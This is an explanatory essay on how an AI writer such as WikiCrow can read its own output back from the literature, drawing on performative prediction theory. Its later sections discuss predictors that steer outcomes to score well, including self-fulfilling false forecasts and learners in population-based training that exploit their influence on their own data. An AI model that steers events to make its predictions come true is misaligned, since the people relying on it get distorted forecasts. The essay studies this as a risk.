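# When an autonomous AI writer reads a literature that contains its own work

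## How an AI writer's texts return to it

An autonomous AI writer is a software system that reads a body of research and publishes summaries of it, with no person directing the individual texts and no aim beyond producing them. Such a system adds to the literature it reads. Its own texts may turn up in its later searches, in papers by people who relied on them, or in the training data for the system's next language model. What this loop does over time is an open question. Predictions in the texts might come true because the system published them, the stock of knowledge might narrow or decay, or the loop might drift towards particular outcomes much as if someone had set them as a goal. No published study seems to have followed one system through the whole loop. Existing studies each test a single link, and a real system makes the links easier to identify.

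### WikiCrow

In December 2023, FutureHouse, a San Francisco non-profit that builds AI systems for biology, introduced WikiCrow, which writes encyclopedia articles on human genes from research papers. Cox, Hammerling and colleagues (*WikiCrow*, 2023) counted 19,255 human protein-coding genes and found proper Wikipedia articles for only 3,639. The other 15,616 had a stub or nothing, and WikiCrow drafted an article for each, drawing on 871,000 papers. Each article took about eight minutes, and with fifty copies running in parallel the whole set took a few days. The team estimated that a human expert would have needed about 60,000 hours.

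WikiCrow is built on PaperQA, a system for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search has just fetched rather than from memory alone. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, PaperQA2. For each gene, WikiCrow sends PaperQA2 four questions, on structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. A language model turns each question into a keyword query for scholarly search services such as Semantic Scholar, which return about a dozen candidate papers. PaperQA2 skips papers whose full text it can't access and splits the others into passages. It ranks the passages by their similarity to the question and gives the top 25 to a language model, which summarises the relevant content of each passage and scores its relevance out of ten. Each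 summary includes the source's journal and citation count.

If the evidence seems insufficient, the model can search again or follow citations. To follow citations, it starts from papers with a passage that scored eight or more, and looks up the papers they cite and the later papers that cite them. A model then writes the section from the highest-scoring summaries and is instructed to cite only those sources. Another model call adds an overview, and a script joins the parts.

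Cox and colleagues checked 100 statements from the first version's articles against their citations and found about 9% incorrect. Often the model had confused genes with similar names, such as GSDMD and GSDME, or misread a phrase like "knockdown of a repressive gene". Rodriques (2024) conceded when announcing the new version in *PaperQA2* that the earlier articles had been less accurate on average than Wikipedia's.

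The test of the new version was stricter. Skarlinski and colleagues generated articles on 240 genes that Wikipedia already covered, shuffled statements from both encyclopedias, hid their origin and paid four experts to grade them. Among the 375 graded statements, 13.5% of WikiCrow's cited a source that did not support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Another 3.5% of WikiCrow's had no citation, compared with 13.6% of Wikipedia's. The 13.5% is not comparable with the 9% from the year before, because the earlier check used single sentences with one source each and had no blinded outside graders. In *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer pointed out that the study had not passed peer review and that graders could accept a statement its source did not support if an undergraduate biologist would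 know it anyway. That leniency applied to both encyclopedias, so it probably distorts the absolute rates more than the comparison.

It matters more for the loop that the experts were told to judge whether a statement matched its source, not whether it was true. A sentence therefore passed if it accurately repeated a paper's mistake.

*Automating Literature Research* (White, 2025) reports that in a later 48-hour run, WikiCrow attempted articles on all 19,255 genes and completed 17,269.

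These figures are now historical. In May 2025 FutureHouse opened a public platform and renamed PaperQA "Crow", as MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* reports. That November, Rodriques and White moved part of the staff into a commercial company, Edison Scientific, as they report in *Announcing Edison Scientific* (2025). The company's list of its systems, *Agents*, has six current entries and two retired ones, and WikiCrow is not among them. Neither organisation appears to have announced WikiCrow's end. Even before these changes, a post on the forum LessWrong, *wikipedia but written by ais*, reported that its author could not work out which version of the articles was online.

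The search system has outlasted the encyclopedia, WikiCrow. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads figures and tables as well as text, across more than 150 million papers and patents. It answers users' questions and supplies the literature search for Kosmos, Edison's system for automating whole research projects. An answer to one user is less public than an encyclopedia article, so it is harder for its text to return to the system by some of the routes below. But xAI runs a public machine-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, where Lawfare found signs of a mass rewrite in March 2026.

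### Autonomous, but without a goal in the world

A tool, such as a keyword search, performs one operation when called, while an agent chooses which operation comes next. White's slides similarly define the agent as the part that developers train and that makes decisions, and the tools and stored state as its untrained environment. PaperQA2 counts as an agent because it can change its search after seeing the previous results. When Skarlinski and colleagues fixed the order of the steps in advance, accuracy fell.

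An autonomous writer is an agent whose texts reach readers without anyone approving each one. WikiCrow partly fit this description. People chose the genes, the four headings and the wording of the prompts, and WikiCrow then wrote the drafts without needing anyone to intervene.

Calling WikiCrow "not goal-directed" means only that it has no objective out in the world. It does have an objective in the sense that it gathers evidence until it has enough to write a section. But nothing in its design compares the present state of kidney research, say, with a preferred state and picks words that would bring the two closer. If the evidence stayed the same and only the effects of the text changed, a lobbyist would write something else, while WikiCrow, as designed, would write the same article. Its prompt tells the model that its answer "will go directly onto Wikipedia", but the purpose of that line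 is to keep stray remarks out of the text. The design alone is not enough to show whether training could still leave a model with a tendency to favour certain consequences.

### One sentence and three ways back

In an invented example, an article by the system says, "Loss of QRN1 slows scarring in the kidney, and researchers regard the gene as a promising drug target." QRN1 is not a real gene. The article cites one mouse study, which gives some support to the first half of the sentence but never mentions drugs, so the graders would have marked the second half as cited but unsupported. That unsupported claim can return to the system as evidence through search, other people's papers or training. The times given for each route are rough orders of magnitude.

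**Retrieval** could take days. The article has to be at a public address, a search service has to index it, and the system has to query that service when it next writes about QRN1 and rank the article high enough to read it. For WikiCrow, the query step failed because FutureHouse put the articles on a website and in a public storage bucket, while PaperQA2 searches scholarly databases and not the open web.

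An accident during the 2024 study shows how much that choice mattered. The team had written multiple-choice questions to test literature search and posted some of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. Other sites copied the questions, and Google indexed the copies. Some human test-takers then scored above 90% on sets where the earlier average was 66.3%, because an ordinary search returned the answers. PaperQA2's results did not change, since it does not use Google. Because people both wrote and found these texts, the episode is evidence about indexing but not about the later steps by which an AI writer's texts return to it.

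Most systems of this kind are more exposed. White and colleagues note that the deep research agents now under development mostly rely on web search, which can leak benchmark questions to them. Several parties could still keep the QRN1 sentence from returning to the system that wrote it. The website's owner can block search engines from the page, a search company can rank it lower, an encyclopedia can refuse to host the text, and the system's builder can exclude the system's own output. In 2023 FutureHouse was in talks with Wikipedia about hosting the gene articles. Wikipedia has since banned AI-generated content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia* page.

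The loop also requires the system to write about the same subject again. FutureHouse ran WikiCrow over the genome more than once, and Cox and colleagues imagined a "Super-pedia" that would write a new version of each article on demand. With a Super-pedia, the old sentence could enter the new text each time someone requested the QRN1 article.

**Readers' papers** take months or years to bring a claim back to the AI writer, and a system that reads only papers has no built-in protection against them. A kidney researcher reads WikiCrow's article on QRN1 and puts the sentence into the introduction of a manuscript, citing the mouse study. The referees don't object, the journal publishes the paper, and Semantic Scholar indexes it. When WikiCrow next writes about QRN1, it reads the claim in a journal paper that gives no sign of where the claim began.

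PaperQA2's citation step could make this more likely, because the new paper cites the mouse study and the system looks up papers that cite its best evidence. A linked paper must connect to at least a third of the high-scoring papers, and the search keeps no more than twelve, breaking ties by taking the most cited first. For a well-studied gene, these rules would tend to exclude a new paper that nobody has cited. For a gene with only one relevant study, a single link is enough, and there may be fewer than twelve candidates. Skarlinski and colleagues report that 44.8% of these citation searches started from a single paper. The risk is therefore greatest for the least-studied genes, which arguably include some of those for which FutureHouse built WikiCrow, although Cox and colleagues maintain that plenty is often known about those.

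The sentence would also look better the second time it appeared, because the article could now cite a journal paper that does call QRN1 promising. A grader following FutureHouse's instructions would mark the statement as supported.

The researcher or a referee could have prevented this by opening the mouse study. Software can do less, since PaperQA3's checks for retractions and predatory journals would not catch a borrowed sentence in an otherwise sound paper. NVIDIA, a supplier to Edison, says Edison has more than 50,000 users, which gives some idea of how many people could carry a sentence into the literature, but not how many would do so without checking it. The pattern can also occur without AI, as Cox and colleagues came across several circular references in Wikipedia articles that people had written.

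Return through **training** takes as long as the gap between one model and its successor. A developer has to collect the article, or a paper that repeats it, and keep it after filtering. A sentence in it then has to affect training enough for the model to reproduce it, and the writer's builder has to adopt that model. A single sentence about an obscure gene would probably have little effect, but a slant common to 17,269 articles might have more.

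FutureHouse controlled little of this. It wrote in its slides *Automating Literature Research* (2024), "We do not train LLM models on article text!" But WikiCrow ran on other companies' models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Anthropic also presents FutureHouse as a customer that builds its agents on Claude. The people best placed to keep the sentence out of training data are therefore the data teams at those companies, who have no particular reason to look for it, and the website's owner, who can ask crawlers to stay away. If the sentence gets in, PaperQA2's instruction to answer from the fetched evidence gives some protection. The first PaperQA had less because it combined the evidence it found with what the model had learned in training.

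Edison now deliberately plans a shorter training route. Under an agreement with the drug company Incyte, Kosmos is to learn from Incyte's data. Fierce Biotech's *Incyte inks deal with Edison Scientific to train AI through drug discovery* quotes Rodriques promising a system in which every experiment, clinical readout and decision "improves the underlying models". Edison Scientific has announced similar plans with Pfizer. If a report by Kosmos shapes one of those decisions, its text comes back as training data through the client's laboratory. These are statements of intent from a company with a product to sell, and they include no results. The arrangement also differs from copying because an experiment can produce an answer that nobody had written down.

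### Claims about nature and claims about a field

Returning to the AI writer through the literature would affect the two halves of the QRN1 sentence differently. One half is about whether loss of the gene slows scarring in the kidney. Publication can affect which experiments people run and how long a mistake goes uncorrected, but it cannot change the answer, and anyone who repeats the mouse study has a chance of finding it.

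An article claiming that researchers regard QRN1 as promising can change the views of researchers who read it. If the article leads several groups to apply for grants, the claim may become true although it was false when the system wrote it. A later check against the literature would confirm the claim but would not reveal that the article had made it true.

A claim about a field can also become outdated because it was published. Edison's Precedent agent answers questions about whether anyone has tried an idea before. If it reported publicly that nobody had tested a drug against QRN1, someone might run the test in response, and the report would then be out of date sooner than if it had stayed private.

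In practice an article will mix the two kinds. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to look for contradictions between papers, and one case concerned the gene LEF1. A 2010 study linked its expression in colorectal tumours to longer survival, and a 2011 study linked it to shorter survival. How LEF1 relates to survival is a question about patients and their tumours, while the conflict between the studies is a fact about the literature. Rodriques hopes that findings of this sort will suggest new hypotheses and experiments. If they do, an article that calls the LEF1 question open helps prompt the experiments that settle it. An article that calls it settled could discourage those experiments, and the literature might then come to agree only because nobody had tested the question again.

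## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the outcome it is about. Such a prediction can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a self-fulfilling example, in which a bank expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a self-defeating one, a forecast of the fastest driving route that becomes wrong because drivers follow it and the route fills up.

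The theory of performative prediction covers one part of the AI writer's loop, where a published claim about a field can affect the later studies the writer reads when revising that claim.

### Predictions that survive their own publication

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that an authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought this difficulty affected predictions about society in general, as distinct from predictions about nature.

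Two papers published in reply in 1954 showed that a public prediction can still come true, provided that the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. A square graph shows why the result holds, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A prediction comes true wherever the response curve meets the diagonal, because the prediction and the outcome are equal there. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so an unbroken curve has to meet it somewhere.

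This proves that a correct prediction exists but gives no practical way to find it. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in more realistic economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

### An article about QRN1

Suppose that the AI writer's article on the invented gene QRN1 states what share of coming studies will support the hypothesis that losing the gene slows kidney scarring. Call the stated share p and the share that results y. Some studies would support the hypothesis whatever the article stated. Others support it only because their authors expected a positive result and chose a design that favoured one, or left a negative result unpublished. Let the response be

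y = 0.2 + 0.5p.

If the article states 0, a fifth of the studies support the hypothesis, and y rises by five percentage points for every ten-point increase in p. These numbers are hypothetical. The field experiments in a later section give a better idea of how strongly reference texts influence real papers.

The writer first states 0.2. The next studies come out at 0.3, so it revises the article to 0.3. The following batch comes out at 0.35, and the one after that at 0.375. Each revision halves the remaining distance to 0.4, where the process settles because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The article is then perfectly calibrated, since it states 0.4 and 40% of studies support the hypothesis, but half of that support exists only because the article predicted it.

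Now suppose researchers follow the article more closely, so that y = −0.1 + 1.2p, with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1. A stated share of 0.5 still reproduces itself, but any departure from 0.5 grows by a fifth with each revision. An article that starts at 0.51 moves to 0.512, then 0.5144, and reaches 1 after 22 revisions. One that starts at 0.49 reaches 0 just as quickly. Two fields studying the same biology could therefore end up unanimous in opposite directions because their first articles differed by two percentage points.

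### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues describe this process in a general form. θ (theta) stands for the numbers that define a predictive model. In the QRN1 example, θ is the single number p. Using the model produces data with a distribution D(θ). Each data point z is one study in the example, and it equals 1 if the study supports the hypothesis and 0 if it does not. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicted z, and in the example it is the squared error (z − p)².

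Retraining means fitting the next model to the data that the current model produced. In symbols, θₜ₊₁ is the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ), where t counts the rounds. For an AI writer, retraining includes rereading the literature and correcting an article, even if the underlying language model stays the same. A performatively stable point, θ_PS, is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Despite the name, small errors near such a point need not die out. With the steeper response above, 0.5 is performatively stable, but after even the slightest error, retraining moves the model further away from it.

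Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε** (epsilon), limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance. Raising p by 0.1 in the first QRN1 case turns 5% of studies from 0 to 1, so ε is 0.5.
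- **Smoothness, β** (beta), limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. The slope of (z − p)² with respect to p is 2(p − z), so β is 2.
- **Strong convexity, γ** (gamma), is the least curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope rises as the model moves. For the squared error γ is also 2.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model, and each round shrinks the distance to that point to at most εβ/γ of what it was. When the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Because that slope rises by at least γ per unit, the best fit moves by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is below 1 when ε < γ/β, so each round brings any two starting models closer together.

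In the QRN1 example, γ/β is 1. The first response has a sensitivity of 0.5, which is why the distance halves each time. The steeper response has a sensitivity of 1.2, so the theorem does not cover it.

For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues also constructed a case in which retraining fails to settle without it. None of the assumptions can therefore be dropped from the theorem, though retraining may still settle when one doesn't hold. Their experiment simulated credit scoring, using real data on borrowers and a formula for how applicants would change features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. The simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't estimate how strongly people respond to real predictions.

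### The best score can go to a false prediction

A stable model fits the data it produces better than any other model would fit the same data, but a different model would have produced different data. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define a model's performative risk as its average loss on the data it produces. The model with the lowest performative risk is the performative optimum, θ_PO.

For the first QRN1 response, the expected squared error on a single study is 0.20 + 0.1p. This is the squared gap between the stated share and the true share, y, plus y(1 − y). The second term remains even when the stated share is right, because some studies come out one way and some the other.

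| Stated share p | Resulting share y | Squared gap | Remaining error y(1 − y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Predicting p = 0 gets the best score. The prediction is false, since a fifth of the studies will support the hypothesis, but it makes the field more uniform and so easier to predict, which improves the score more than the inaccuracy lowers it.

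Retraining would never lead from 0.4 to 0, because on the data that an article at 0.4 has produced, the switch would raise the error from 0.24 to 0.40. The share of supporting studies falls to 0.2, and the error to 0.20, only after the article at 0 is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to predict well: learning, which improves the fit to current data, and steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier, as the switch to 0 does. The next section is about whether training could lead a model to steer without anyone intending it.

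The conflict depends on what the score measures. If it measured the overall share instead of single studies, only the squared gap would count, and the best report would be 0.4, the stable point. With the steeper response, retraining and optimising also agree, but the result is less reassuring. At either extreme, the studies are unanimous and the article has no errors, so it can have a perfect record even if the hypothesis is false. At 0.5, the only other stable point, the expected error is 0.25, the highest for any report.

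When the influence is weak, the distance between the two points is limited. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. For the first QRN1 response, L is 1, so the limit is 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. The guarantee is too loose to be very reassuring in that case.

### Self-defeating predictions

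How people respond to a prediction is an empirical question. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, distinguishes a bandwagon effect, in which voters shift towards the party leading the polls, from an underdog effect, in which they shift towards a party that trails. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment that found evidence of the bandwagon effect but none of the underdog effect. Scientists might respond differently from voters, since a claim that looks secure is also an attractive target for a critical study.

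Suppose that the article on QRN1 provokes such studies, so that y = 0.6 − 0.5p. If the article first states 0.6 and is then updated to match each result, support goes to 0.3, then 0.45, 0.375 and 0.4125. Each overshoot is half the size of the last, and support settles at 0.4. This is the same number as in the self-fulfilling case, but here the article has lowered support from the 0.6 that would have resulted if it had stated 0. Calibration at 0.4 therefore doesn't show whether the article raised or lowered support. The best-scoring report in this case is 0.425, which is also false, but only slightly.

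A stronger reaction prevents the article from settling. With y = 0.88 − 1.2p, again with a floor at 0, a prediction of 0.4 would still be correct, but the revisions swing further above and below it until they alternate between 0 and 0.88.

Sudden jumps can remove the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. A funder that stops paying for replications once a claim has majority support would have this effect on a literature.

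A forecaster can overcome the jumps by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that calibrated predictions are always achievable, however outcomes respond to them, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. The forecaster takes an algorithm that keeps its forecasts calibrated against any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chooses, runs it for many rounds and stores each round's predictor. For every new prediction, the forecaster picks one of the stored predictors at random. This is harder to do on an encyclopedia page, because all its readers see the same number until the next edition.

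Perdomo also showed that calibrated forecasts can be very inaccurate. In his example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and one point below it for higher ones, so no single forecast is correct. A random mix of 0.5 and a number just above it is correct on average, and it passes every continuous statistical test to within any chosen margin. But its squared error is about 0.25, practically the worst possible, while a forecaster who stated 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.01. He proved more generally that, for yes-or-no outcomes, calibration against a suitable set of tests implies performative stability. An observer who saw only the calibrated forecasts and their outcomes might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on events.

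### Measuring the influence from successive editions

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies responses of the same form as the QRN1 example. The outcome is a part that does not depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal, plus the model's prediction times a feedback strength. In the first QRN1 response, the stable signal is 0.2 and the feedback strength is 0.5.

Three successive editions are enough to recover both numbers. The article stated 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35. The second change (0.05) is half the first (0.1), so the feedback strength is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.2 from 0.3 leaves a stable signal of 0.2. The AI writer could then calculate the stable point, 0.4, without further revisions. More usefully, it could tell readers that only half of the support at that point is independent of the article.

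The calculation works only while the article is still changing. Once it has settled at 0.4, every later edition and every later batch of studies gives 0.4. The record would look the same whether the field followed the article, reacted against it or ignored it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved a related result for models that predict outcomes for individuals. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same features, data from its use cannot in general separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Random variation in the predictions can solve this problem, and predictions that come in discrete steps can also solve it under further conditions. Both solutions require a record of the prediction each person received. Research papers seldom record which summaries their authors had read,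 so the data needed to apply either solution to a literature mostly do not exist.

Hardt's main result concerns feedback that is too strong for the 2020 theorem. Suppose the model minimises its squared error plus a penalty of δ (delta) times the square of its prediction. Each new prediction is then the observed average divided by 1 + δ, and retraining converges whenever the feedback strength, ignoring its sign, is below 1 + δ. The penalty distorts the size of the predictions, but if the feedback is positive and equally strong for every item, they end up in the same order as the stable signals. Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on how the model ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining, with a suitable penalty or rescaling, would still eventually rank items by quality.

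This helps a ranking more than it helps the article on QRN1. With the response −0.1 + 1.2p, a penalty of δ = 1 stops the field from splitting between two extremes, but only by sending every starting point to 0.

Items can also end up in the wrong order when some fields follow the reference more closely than others. For example, the response might be 0.2 + 0.5p for QRN1 and 0.1 + 0.8p for a second invented gene. If the articles stated 0 for both, QRN1 would have twice as much support as the other gene, but after ordinary retraining QRN1 settles at 0.4 and the other gene at 0.5. Hardt's equations allow for this because feedback that varies between items rescales each signal by a different amount. Feedback may well be strongest in small fields, where researchers have few other summaries to read.

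### Where a literature departs from the theory

The basic theory assumes an immediate response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the distribution map "stateless", meaning that the same model always leads to the same data, whatever came before. But studies take years, and many that appear after an article began before it was published. Suppose the share of supporting studies moves only a fifth of the way each year towards the value in the QRN1 formula. Annual editions would then state 0.2, 0.22 and 0.238. They would still approach 0.4, but would close only a tenth of the gap each year instead of half. Hardt's calculation, applied to these editions, would give a feedback strength of 0.9 and a stable signal of 0.04, instead of 0.5 and 0.2. Extensions of the theory prove convergence for some slow responses, but measuring the influence then requires knowing how slow the response is.

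A literature also has many writers, and *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the corresponding equilibrium for several predictors, where each model is the best fit to the data that all of them produce together. Repeated retraining converges to this equilibrium under conditions like those of the 2020 theorem. If ten equally influential articles on QRN1 shared the influence of the original one, and all were repeatedly corrected to match the latest results, their numbers would still settle at 0.4. But an experiment that changed the number in only one article would measure a feedback strength of 0.05, a tenth of the joint effect. It could therefore understate the effect of many texts changing together, as they might if the same language model had written them.

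Competition also weakens the incentive to steer. If each of the ten articles stated the number that scored best given the other nine, they would settle at about 0.39, whereas a single article with all the influence would state 0.

The theory is harder to extend from numbers to text. An article that calls a gene "promising" doesn't state a share, and readers may react to the wording, the cited study or the fact that the page exists. The theory can represent all of this if θ stands for the whole language model and D(θ) for the papers that follow. But the 2020 theorem then no longer applies, because the loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters.

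Hardt avoids this difficulty by working with a language model's probabilities for the next word instead of its parameters. If a fixed share of every training set is fresh, real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's probabilities converge to those of real text. With 90% model-written text, the gap between the two shrinks by a tenth in each round. Keeping all the old text in the training set slows convergence but does not prevent it, as long as enough real text keeps arriving. The calculation assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. It also assumes that the model has not influenced the real text, which is more doubtful for an AI writer. A human author who copies the sentence about QRN1 into a paper produces text that a developer would count as fresh.

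A scientific literature is better protected than an election or a market in one respect, because experiments can reduce the influence of expectations. Suppose that a more objective way to measure scarring leaves researchers less room to find what they expect, and the response changes from 0.2 + 0.5p to 0.2 + 0.1p. An article that predicts 0.4 then gets a share of 0.24. Updating the prediction to 0.24 gives a share of 0.224, and further updates settle at about 0.222. Hardt proved a general result for responses that change over time: if the feedback stays weak enough and the response eventually settles, retraining converges to the new stable point wherever it started. Retraining would then remove most of the support that existed only because an article had predicted it.

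This correction works only if someone keeps running studies. In the theory, new data arrive every round, whatever the model predicted. But if the article discourages all further studies, its last number will stay in place. The formula for y cannot represent this outcome, because the share of supporting studies is undefined when there are no studies.

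## Can a predictor without goals favour self-fulfilling answers?

In the first QRN1 example, the report with the best score was false, and publishing it would have changed the field. But a score has no effect until a training process uses it. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, disagree about whether training a model only to predict could lead it to answers that change the world. They mostly have in mind "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Nobody scores an AI writer's articles as forecasts, so the arguments need some adjustment before they apply to such a writer.

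### Two arguments for concern

Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a start-up that is building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern objects that once everyone consults the machine, it will no longer be a passive observer, because its answers will shape events. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training favours the model whose predictions come closest to what happens.
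2. For some questions, what happens depends on the prediction.
3. On those questions, a prediction that makes itself true comes closer to what happens than one that does not.
4. Training therefore favours self-fulfilling predictions, even if nobody gave the model a goal.

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, because "what happens" could mean either events recorded before training or events that follow the model's own answers.

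Stuart Armstrong argues that requiring accurate public predictions can cause harm even if the predictor has no preference among outcomes. He imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and could give up to £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then rewrites the cheque for one pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If he added a pound instead, the only accurate prediction would be £2 million. In both cases the accurate answer depends only on how the donor reacts, not on the £1 million he had planned to give. Requiring accurate public predictions can therefore lead to an outcome far from what would have happened without a prediction, and possibly much worse.

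The donor's response has a slope of exactly one, which is where the convergence theorem for retraining stops applying. A forecaster who met him repeatedly and corrected the prediction by a pound each time would need a million meetings to get from £1 million to zero, though no prediction would be wrong by more than a pound. The danger in this example is therefore greatest for a system that searches for an exactly self-consistent answer, and much smaller for one that corrects itself gradually.

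Armstrong accepts that few donors behave like this. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If an AI forecasts zero profit for a sound company, the owner may assume that disaster is coming and close it, which makes the forecast true. If it forecasts a hundred times the usual profit, the owner may drop every steady project for the one gamble that could earn so much. One objection is that a simple predictor trained on past records would never find such answers, because nothing in the records resembles them. Armstrong replies that a system could learn to find them gradually, starting from ordinary forecasts that affect behaviour a little.

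A predictor might not need to understand itself to favour self-fulfilling answers. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, described a predictor that models most of the world coarsely and examines a part of it closely only if the detail improves its predictions. Such a system might never examine itself. But the sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, points out that it could still learn from the outside that its predictions tend to come true. If it relied on that fact when choosing an answer, many answers could look accurate, since each would seem likely to come true once published. This is hypothetical, but it means that the lack of a detailed self-model is weak protection.

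### What ordinary training rewards

The main reply to Demski's argument is that training on a fixed dataset doesn't favour self-fulfilling answers. Suppose a developer trains a model on papers that all appeared before the model existed. Training computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The model's outputs can't change the correct answers, because those were recorded before it produced anything. A strange output that would make later text easier to predict if that text could still change only makes the current prediction less accurate, so training discourages it.

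This reply is right about what training rewards, but a model may behave differently on questions unlike those it trained on. The reply also assumes that the training data stay fixed, whereas an AI writer's successor will train on papers that people wrote after reading the writer's articles.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what changes when outcomes follow the answers. One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Let p be the published probability of a run and f(p) the probability that results once depositors have read it:

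f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The prediction is accurate at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where the last term is zero. If the loss is the squared error, its expected value is p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p). As p rises, this changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

where f′(p) is how fast the true probability responds to the published one. The first part measures inaccuracy. The second part measures how far a higher p would make the outcome itself easier or harder to predict, and an algorithm that acted on it would be steering.

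In ordinary training, the AI publishes p, the run happens or does not, and the algorithm calculates how a different p would have scored on the same outcome. This ignores p's effect on the outcome, so on average only the first part enters the gradient. At 0.9 that part is zero, so the prediction stays there. If the AI had started just below 0.6, its prediction would have moved down to 0.1, while from just above 0.6 it would have moved up to 0.9. Both end points are self-fulfilling and neither has an advantage in training, so which one the AI reaches depends on where it started.

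At 0.9, an algorithm that used both parts would instead raise p further, because the second part is about −0.51 there and a higher p would lower the expected loss. The loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, but only 0.054 at p = 1, the lowest for any prediction. The best-scoring AI would therefore predict a run with certainty, and a run would then happen 94.6% of the time.

Whether collecting data after deployment creates an incentive to steer outcomes depends on how the algorithm uses the data. Oesterheld and colleagues give two methods that would create one. Policy-gradient methods, common in reinforcement learning, try varied answers and reinforce those that are followed by good scores. Another method learns to estimate the score for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest estimate. Both methods treat a good score the same whether the answer predicted the outcome or influenced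 it.

### When developers keep the best versions

Even if no training step accounts for the model's influence, a developer may train many versions and keep those that score best. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if a search over training settings judges them by the score a model accumulates over time, it would favour settings that produce models that exploit their influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already tested this with small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The "shift" in the title is a change that a system's outputs cause in its own input data. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not.

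Their first "unit test" asks a learner to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it removes all the randomness from one of the next two numbers. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes such predictions.

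In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner on the current reward alone, so it should defect every time, although a learner that always cooperated would get more reward overall.

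With ordinary training, the learners passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At set intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The researchers did not change the performance measure, but learners in large populations now often failed. Failures were more common with larger populations, which ranged from 10 to 100 to 1,000 learners, and with shorter intervals.

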